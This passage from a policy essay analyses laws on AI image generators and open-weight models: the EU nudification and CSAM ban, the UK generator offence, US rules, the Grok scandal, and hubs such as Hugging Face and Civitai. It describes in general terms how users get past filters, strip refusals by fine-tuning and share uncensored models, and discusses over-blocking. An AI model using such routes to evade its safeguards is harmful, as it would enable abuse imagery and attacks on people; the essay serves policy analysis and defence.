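- **Storage and destruction:** where testers keep images, requests and altered weights, for how long, and who checks that they have destroyed them.
- **Welfare:** limits on exposure, access to counselling, and the right to stop.
- **Breaches:** which mistakes lead to a warning, which end the authorisation, and which remove the legal defence altogether.

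## Legal duties on makers of image, video and audio generators

A developer with permission to test its generator can find out whether it will produce illegal images, but other laws determine whether the developer must act on the result.

Some of these laws ban building or supplying a generator for an unlawful purpose, so developers comply by not doing so. These laws work well against a site that advertises undressing women. They are harder to use against the same software sold as a photo editor, because prosecutors then have to show that it was meant for abuse.

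Other laws require general-purpose tools to have adequate safeguards. The developer has to work out how people are likely to misuse its generator, take reasonable steps to stop them, and repair the safeguards when people get past them. Responsible developers have to do much more under these laws, but the laws also apply to careless companies that never intended harm.

Lawmakers can also penalise the people who make or share abusive images and the platforms that leave them online. These laws usually apply only after someone has made an image, and a developer that runs no platform can largely ignore them when it designs a model.

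The EU now uses all three designs. The UK has so far relied mainly on banning tools and punishing users, and US federal law concentrates on users and platforms.

### The Grok scandal

Misuse of a hosted service led to the change in European law. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let users of the social network X edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. People replied to women's photographs and asked Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and the edited pictures appeared publicly on X. iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls.

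The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexual images in 11 days, and Eunews reports that about 20,000 images depicted children. The group extrapolated from a sample and counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudity, so many would not meet a legal definition of intimate or abusive material. Even if only one in ten did, there would be 300,000 such images.

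xAI held the weights, saw every request and controlled the network where the pictures appeared, so it could have used any of the safeguards available to a hosted service. It could have refused to remove clothing from uploaded photographs, checked each picture before posting it, and suspended accounts that kept asking.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image editing on its platform to paying subscribers. This linked requests to a payment record but left the feature open to anyone willing to pay. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped all users from using the Grok account on X to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing.

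These changes did not fix the separate Grok chatbot. Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, all clothed, and in many cases warned Grok that the person had not agreed. Reuters reported in February 2026 that Grok returned sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. The journalists chose the requests, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary users succeeded. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or similar requests, which shows that xAI could have done better with existing technology.

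Regulators responded under existing laws. The European Commission, the UK's communications and privacy regulators, and Ireland's data protection authority opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that privacy regulators also issued a joint statement on behalf of 61 authorities, reminding developers that their image generators must comply with the law.

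The European investigations relied on laws about online platforms and personal data, which do not directly require a generator to have safeguards. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, at first considered the existing laws sufficient. The European Parliament disagreed, and on 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed on an explicit ban (Euronews, 2026).

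### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One concerns intimate material of identifiable people who have not consented, and the other child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both took effect on 2 December 2026 and apply to placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it.

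| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Realistic images, video or audio of a person's intimate parts or of a person in sexually explicit activity | Pictures that expose no intimate parts and show no explicit activity; cartoonish or physically impossible bodies |
| Person shown | An identifiable real person | An adult who does not exist |
| Edits to intimate pictures | Edits that expose more or change the sexual activity | A new background, a caption, or better contrast |
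| Consent | No consent, or consent that was vague, pressured or merely implied | Explicit consent to that particular use; some medical uses when a patient cannot consent |
| CSAM | Real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic material | Cases where national law provides a defence, such as criminal investigation |

The ban covers a sexual recording in a cloned voice, but not a cloned voice used for fraud. It also leaves out many of the pictures in the Grok scandal, because an ordinary bikini exposes none of the body parts on the regulation's list. A woman whose colleagues circulate such a picture may still have a claim under privacy or harassment law, but her claim would not show that the generator was illegal.

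Under the AI Act, a provider is a business or person that supplies an AI system. A provider breaks the new rules if its system is intended to produce the banned material. It also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that people can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

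A user breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material, so making it by accident is not an offence. The AI Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The case of a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore a matter for national criminal law.

### What counts as a sufficient safeguard

The regulation does not prescribe any particular safeguard. Examples in Recital 12, part of its explanatory introduction, include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way to report misuse. Safeguards must be reasonable for the system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing it. The provider must allow for foreseeable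 attempts to get round the safeguards.

Both the binding article and the recital require safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, but only the recital adds that reducing the likelihood sufficiently may be enough. This leaves it unclear how many failures are allowed. If people make 100,000 attempts a month to undress someone with an image editor, and its safeguards stop 99.5% of them, the editor still produces 500 illegal pictures a month. The regulation gives no figure for judging whether that is good enough. A comparison with similar services would help, since a provider could hardly call its safeguards state of the art if its competitors let through only 50 out of the same number of attempts.

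The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines the day the EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Comments close on 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before the guidelines are final.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for small and medium-sized businesses it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €140 million, while a nudification business with a turnover of €3 million could owe at most €210,000, which is less than a month's revenue. The lower limit protects honest start-ups, but it also makes the fine a weak deterrent for a small business whose product is illegal.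 Authorities will also need to take the product off the market.

### A hosted image editor

Suppose a company runs a website that edits people's photographs as they request. It markets the editor for holiday pictures and shop listings, so making intimate images is not its purpose, but some users will predictably ask the editor to undress people. If such requests repeatedly work, the company is not allowed to offer the editor in the EU without adequate safeguards.

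The company could refuse requests to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. It could also check the finished picture, since users can describe an abusive edit in innocent words. It could provide a reporting form and, within the limits of privacy law, watch for accounts that repeatedly attempt such edits. If someone finds a wording that gets past the filter, the company has to treat that as misuse and correct it, because the person has not modified the system.

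A company would probably not break the rules because of one isolated result, since the outcome has to be reproducible. If 50 people got the same kind of picture from the same request and the company did nothing for a month after the first report, it would have a very weak defence.

An editor designed for adult performers is meant to make intimate images, so it would instead need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that the user ticks to claim permission would be poor evidence, because the user may not be the person in the picture.

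xAI's January 2026 changes would probably not have met these rules for any pictures that exposed intimate parts, because the company fixed the route that had attracted publicity but left a similar one open in its own chatbot.

### An open model that a stranger alters

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose image generator. Six weeks later, someone else fine-tunes the model on pornography and sells the altered copy as a nudification tool.

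The stranger's legal position is clear because the altered tool is meant to produce banned material. The case would be harder if he gave the tool away as a hobby, because under the AI Act, placing something on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can still be commercial, but he could argue that his was not.

The original developer's position is much less certain. Publishing under an open-source licence does not exempt the developer from the ban, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover its prohibitions. But the ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. A developer that uploaded only weights, with no interface, could argue that it had not supplied a system. Recital 12 weakens that argument because it mentions open-source releases when explaining how providers should correct misuse.

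The outcome may depend on whether the stranger made a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model on a large new dataset presumably counts, but switching off a filter that came with the weights presumably does not. A developer that relies on a detachable filter is therefore taking a legal risk. Brief fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the regulation sets no threshold of time, money or skill for a significant modification.

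A tampering evaluation could provide this evidence. The developer would struggle to call the change significant if testers showed that a novice could restore the banned ability in ten minutes for a few dollars, but would have a good case if three specialists needed two weeks and a large new dataset. The final guidelines could make the test workable by defining significance in terms of the skill, time, money and data a change requires.

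The developer may also have to respond when people report misuse. Under Recital 12, it should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The developer cannot recall copies, but it could stop offering the weak version, strengthen the next one and report altered copies to the model hubs that carry them.

A developer that filtered its training data, tested the model after fine-tuning and kept records would therefore be in a fairly strong legal position, but the altered copy would still circulate. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models more fully. Extending liability to every later alteration would be a mistake, because the original developer cannot control what strangers do. It would be fairer to hold the developer responsible for how easily people can make such alterations,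 which it can measure and influence before release.

### The UK ban on CSAM generators

The UK offence covers a tool whether or not anyone has used it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for creating CSAM or helping to create it. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover a file of weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

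The EU ban does not cover possession, but the UK offence does, so police who find an altered generator on a suspect's laptop can bring a case without proving that the suspect made any images with it. This helps against people who delete their images or who trade models without making images themselves.

The person charged has to prove any defence. Someone accused of possession can show that they received the generator without requesting it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone accused of possessing or supplying one can show that they did not know, or have reason to suspect, what it was. The defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom that apply to abuse images also apply here. The defence for authorised testing is separate and depends on regulations that ministers have yet to make.

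Internet companies that only transmit data are protected. A company that stores a generator for a user is protected if it did not know what the file was and, once it finds out, promptly removes it or blocks access to it. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models to make CSAM. The wording of the offence supports this, because a developer does not make a general-purpose generator "for use for creating" abuse images. But the Act does not exempt developers, and a factsheet does not bind the courts. Being a developer would not be a defence for a company that knowingly kept supplying someone else's abusive version of its model.

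The offence was not in force when the Act became law in spring 2026, and the official text still marked it as prospective that August. Until ministers bring it into force, UK law bans the images but does not ban the generator used to make them. They may have done so since August, so anyone relying on the offence should check its current status.

According to the law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, the Act separately bans making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", the legal name for nudification tools, which make fake intimate images of adults. Wiggin also describes a new offence of creating or supplying an AI chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Companies can now be criminally liable for offences that senior managers commit within their apparent authority, so a nudification firm can no longer easily avoid liability by blaming an individual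 executive.

Neither ban on image generators would have required xAI to add safeguards to a general-purpose editor. To require such safeguards, ministers would have to use their new power to impose safety duties on AI services.

### The United States

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require generators to have safeguards, and it does not criminalise making an image without publishing or threatening to publish it.

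Shultz and colleagues contrast the American deadline and a similar one in the UK with EU law, which sets no fixed time limit for removal. A deadline limits how far an image spreads, but the victim usually has to find the image first.

Some states go further. Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The word "sole" protects developers of general-purpose systems, but the maker of a nudification tool could try to avoid the ban by adding a few harmless features.

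California focuses on the businesses that keep sexual-deepfake services running. Victims can sue a company that knowingly helps such a service operate, and the law presumes that the company knew if it keeps helping for 30 days after receiving evidence. This puts pressure on web hosts and payment firms, which are much easier to find than an anonymous site owner and have more to lose.

### Whether enforcement works

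In the first check of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, found that the sites together drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over 6 million of them from the EU, and had no meaningful safeguards.

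*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) similarly reports that most of the biggest sites were accessible in at least two EU countries. But its co-author Benjamin Shultz is also the lead author of Agora's October study, so the two findings may not be independent.

A check on the first day shows that the operators did not leave voluntarily, but not whether enforcement works, because authorities had hardly had time to act. The figures are more useful as a baseline. If researchers repeat the count every month, from several countries and including replacement addresses, they can see whether visits fall or just move elsewhere.

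Only one of the ten sites seemed to have disappeared, and it was governed by Estonian law. Authorities can act against an operator inside the EU more easily than one offshore, but one site is very little evidence that location made the difference. The AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU, but an authority may have no practical way to collect a fine from an anonymous company abroad. Blocking the sites within the EU would affect at most about a sixth of their October visits.

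Enforcement is also divided. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, are the main enforcers, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and systems embedded in the largest platforms, so a case about Grok on X would go there. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it intends to. Before the ban took effect, one national regulator said the EU had "not yet fully defined" the practical arrangements, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

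The companies that bring users to these tools may be easier to influence. Techkoll reports that the Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps are available or spreading on their services, and what they have done about it. Euronews puts worldwide downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million, though this does not show how many people used the apps or how many abusive images they made.

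App stores can remove nudification apps quickly once someone identifies them. After the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, published a list of these apps in January 2026, Apple removed 28 of those listed. That number does not show how many users found a replacement.

Lawsuits have made some nudification sites less available. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025 his office reported that ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. However, a site that blocks Californians can still serve people elsewhere, and the office did not measure how many visitors moved to other sites.

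The effect of cutting off payments is even harder to judge, because a site that loses card payments can switch to cryptocurrency or disguise its sales through another business, and visitor counts do not show how many people pay. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that offers the first few pictures free to anyone with an email address. Cutting off its payments would not stop a casual offender who wants only one picture, unless the loss of income closed the service.

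Shultz and colleagues also point out that the ban applies to AI systems, so it may not cover "gateway" pages, which link to nudification tools but contain no generator. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated imagery that was live at the time. For 22 members, they found gateway pages that placed the link beside the politician's biography or portrait. They recommend extending the ban to gateway sites and giving search engines, hosts, payment firms and app stores duties to prevent abuse.

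### Over-blocking and flexible wording

A developer that fears a large fine may block much more than the law requires. Vague wording increases this risk, because a cautious lawyer will advise blocking anything doubtful. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the EU ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but warned that lawmakers had to design it carefully to spare legitimate uses.

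Suppose an editor receives 10 million harmless requests a month and 20,000 abusive ones. Its developer can choose between two filters.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| Abusive pictures produced | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The stricter filter prevents 800 abusive pictures and refuses another 90,000 harmless requests. That may be acceptable if most of the refused requests are to edit holiday photographs, which people can do elsewhere. It is more serious if the filter repeatedly refuses the same users, such as artists, sex educators or a charity that teaches women to check for breast cancer. The EU ban penalises the developer for the abusive pictures but not for the refusals, so the developer has little legal reason to look for a filter that reduces both.

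The regulation limits this problem. Its ban does not cover nude pictures of fictional adults, non-realistic art or swimwear, so a developer that refuses all of them is going beyond the law. The regulation also requires only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, so a small company does not need the same monitoring team as a social network.

A fixed list of safeguards would give developers more certainty than the flexible wording, but it would work badly. A list written before the Grok scandal might have required a filter on written requests and a rule against nudity in the terms of service. A company could have met both requirements while users could still digitally undress people with its image editor. The list would also go out of date as generators moved from images to video and users found new ways around the filters, and each revision could take years.

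The Commission can reduce the uncertainty without writing such a list. In its guidelines, it could work through common cases, including a photo editor, a medical tool and an open-weight release, and say which combinations of safeguards would normally be adequate in each. It could also ask developers to report how many harmless requests they refuse and how many abusive ones get through. A regulator could then challenge a developer whose filter refuses 100,000 harmless requests a month when a competitor's provides the same protection while refusing 10,000.

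## Rules for publishing and hosting open-weight models

The EU's nudification ban applies to AI systems that produce certain kinds of image, while other laws apply to the underlying model, whatever it produces. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with large text models and catastrophic misuse in mind, and the laws put few duties on the hubs and cloud companies that handle a model after its release.

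### What the EU requires of an open model

The AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A developer that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence has fewer duties than other developers, unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning its abilities are among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm.

| Duty | Other models | Free and open-source models | Any model with systemic risk |
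|---|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

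To qualify for the lighter duties, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 rule out licences that ban commercial use or set limits based on a company's number of users. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A model can have open weights without counting as free and open-source in the EU.

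The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights used for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

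The Llama model is well above the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is well below it, although DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. The amount of computing used in training is easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Commission can correct for this by changing the threshold or designating individual models. According to the Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. Open image generators have generally been trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the systemic-risk duties do not normally apply to the models that offenders use to make CSAM.

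The duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model, although existing copies of an open-weight model would remain in use. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems but did not change these dates.

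### When an altered model gets a new provider

Someone who alters a general-purpose model can legally become its provider, with duties that cover the alteration. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens if the alteration takes more than a third as much computing as the original training.

A third of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning that model on 305 million tokens, the amount used in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack, would take about 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations. This is roughly 17,000 times less than the amount that would make the attacker a provider, and removing a model's refusals usually takes much less compute than this attack.

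The rule sensibly spares organisations that adapt a model for their own work, but a person who strips a model's safeguards and shares the result will also almost never take on a provider's duties. They may still break another law, such as the nudification ban, if they supply a tool that makes intimate images, but no such law usually covers a text model without refusals. The Commission could close part of this gap by adding a second test of whether the person set out to remove the safeguards of a model with systemic risk. Many of these people are anonymous, so the main benefit would be to give hubs a clear legal reason to remove the files.

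### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and may release the model only if the remaining risk is within that limit, with a safety margin.

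Two of the requirements matter especially for open weights. Safeguards must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. Together, these requirements come close to mandating a tampering evaluation like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

The code also requires developers to protect weights from theft until they publish them, but it exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. The exemption makes sense in terms of marginal risk, but it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's release levels, because one careless release loosens the rule for everyone else.

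The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, then the best-known Western developer of open-weight models, refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list included no leading Chinese developer. Most of the first signatories were companies that keep their strongest models closed. Companies can join at any time, so the current list may differ.

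### The voluntary US review

The US government has no general power to stop a developer from releasing a model. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a review in which developers can give security agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order does not let the government approve or block a launch.

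The White House presented the detailed framework to technology companies on 4 August. It would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Officials could still ask to review an exempt open model if its abilities improved sharply.

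These accounts come from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the process can check them against the text. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework and that the models it covered were unclear. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer therefore can't tell whether its next model is exempt, or what would end the exemption.

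Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the reports are right, publishing the weights would exempt the newer model from the review, even though Meta would have less control over it.

Congress has considered stronger rules. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An earlier bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

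### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It has no exemption for open weights. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model at release, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

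New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law closely. The state will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and can fine them up to $3 million for repeated violations. The original bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on disclosure.

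So neither state can block a model's release because the model is dangerous. They can penalise a large developer for breaking a published promise to test its models for tampering, but they do not require that promise. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes many capable open models. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took less than half that many, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth. Incident reports will probably be less informative for open models, since a developer that cannot see how people use its model will usually learn of a serious incident from the news or the police.

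### Are duties on open models pointless?

A common objection to all these laws is that they require developers to test and protect only the official version of a model, while criminals will use a copy with the safeguards removed.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. The test shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that a novice could have followed the answer. MacCarthy also quotes and responds to the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

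MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave the safeguards out. This is the weaker part of his case, because the operator of a hosted model can watch for both methods and close the accounts involved, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

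His stronger point is that the government should ban models that fail their safety tests, and enforce the ban against hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people would still find copies, but he expects a banned model to become about as unattractive to ordinary users as other goods sold on the dark web. For companies beyond US law, he proposes cooperating with China and requiring companies to comply with safety rules before they can sell in the US.

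The futility argument is largely right about refusal training and most other safeguards that developers add to a finished model. It does not apply to a duty to test before publication, because the developer can still withhold the weights. A test can also show that a model is safe enough to publish, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss. The criticism is fair for laws based only on whether the official version refuses harmful requests, but not for laws based on what the model can do after tampering.

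MacCarthy overstates how much attackers depend on large companies. He writes that they would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on a big cloud company's servers. But in 2023 the French developer Mistral released its first model through a file-sharing link. Earlier that year, somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model, which was meant for approved researchers, and copies also spread through file sharing. A ban would therefore mostly affect people unwilling to get models this way, and their number depends largely on how hubs behave.

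### Hugging Face

Besides storing models for download, a hub can run apps that let visitors use a model in a web browser. An app on the hub's own machines is a hosted service, so the hub can require filters, keep records and switch the app off.

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models that uploaders had tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The number of uploads doesn't measure harm, because hubs often carry several versions of the same model and some people want a model without refusals for fiction or security research. The count also excludes altered models that nobody tagged.

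Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. The policy is less clear about general models whose refusals have been removed. In early October the company removed an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other unrestricted models on the site, and that other uploaders were still advertising models for attacks. One claimed that testers had used its model to produce working ransomware. The company did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

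There is some evidence that open-weight models could help attackers. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its restrictions. Known flaws are less dangerous than new ones because careful users will have installed the fixes, but many people update late.

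An altered model just answers questions, and its owner may have no bad purpose, as Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker. That does not justify hosting a model that its uploader advertises for crime. A hub could start by removing models based on their uploaders' descriptions, which needs no technical test. Uploaders would soon learn to write blander descriptions, so the hub would also have to examine what the most capable models do.

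The apps are a more serious failure, because Hugging Face could control them completely. The campaign group AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing apps on the site, and seven produced a fake nude from a simple request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 3% of the tools had any moderation. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

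Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content can lose its protection from liability if it learns of something illegal and does not act promptly. This rule helps against abuse images and tools that are themselves banned, but much less against text models without refusals, which are generally lawful to possess and share. For those models, the hub's own policy is usually the only rule, and Hugging Face seems to enforce its policy case by case.

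Researchers have begun to treat distribution as a risk in itself. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by distributors, as well as developers and governments, could contribute to such an attack.

### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai, a hub for image and video models, changed its rules when payment firms threatened its income. Users had uploaded many small add-on models that let a general image generator reproduce a particular person's face and body. Civitai banned sexual images of real people, but anyone could download an add-on and use it elsewhere. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women.

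In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor wanted it to remove lawful adult content too, and stopped processing its payments in May. Later that month Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, even when the content was harmless. It cited both new deepfake laws and its payment partners, so payment pressure was probably a major cause of the ban, but not the only one.

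Many of the removed models soon reappeared. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had organised to save them and had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. If most of the models in the Oxford count were removed, roughly one in seven of them reappeared there. The two counts used different methods, and neither covers private copies, so the proportion that survived must be higher. But people could no longer find these models by browsing Civitai, which probably stopped some casual users.

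Payment firms can act within weeks, while a law takes years. They can also force a hub to remove lawful material, and neither the hub nor its users have much right of appeal. Their influence depends on the hub needing card payments, so it would be weaker against a site that is free or takes cryptocurrency, and it would not affect people who swap files directly. It would be better for lawmakers to define the material that hubs must remove, and for payment firms to act against hubs that persistently refuse.

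### Cloud companies

Controls on cloud companies matter most for very large models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs about 500 gigabytes of fast memory. A good home graphics card has perhaps 24 gigabytes, so most people will have to rent machines to run such a model at a useful speed. An early Stable Diffusion model has about a billion weights and needs only around 2 gigabytes. Controls on cloud companies might therefore hinder someone who wants the largest open models to help with a cyberattack, but they will do almost nothing about abuse images made at home.

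A cloud company could check customers' identities, ban specified models in its terms and respond to reports of abuse. Detecting a banned model would be much harder, because the company does not normally inspect what customers run and many customers have good reasons for privacy. Checking files against a list of hashes would find exact copies of a banned model but not altered ones.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. This would help trace foreign groups building powerful models, but it would not cover American customers or anyone who briefly rented a machine to run a model that someone else had altered.

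### Export controls

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). A government can apply them to model weights most easily while one company still holds the only copies. The government can require that company to get a licence before sending the weights abroad or letting foreigners use the model.

The US has tried to control both the export of model weights and access to hosted models. A rule of January 2025 controlled the export of certain closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the US, access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How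 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

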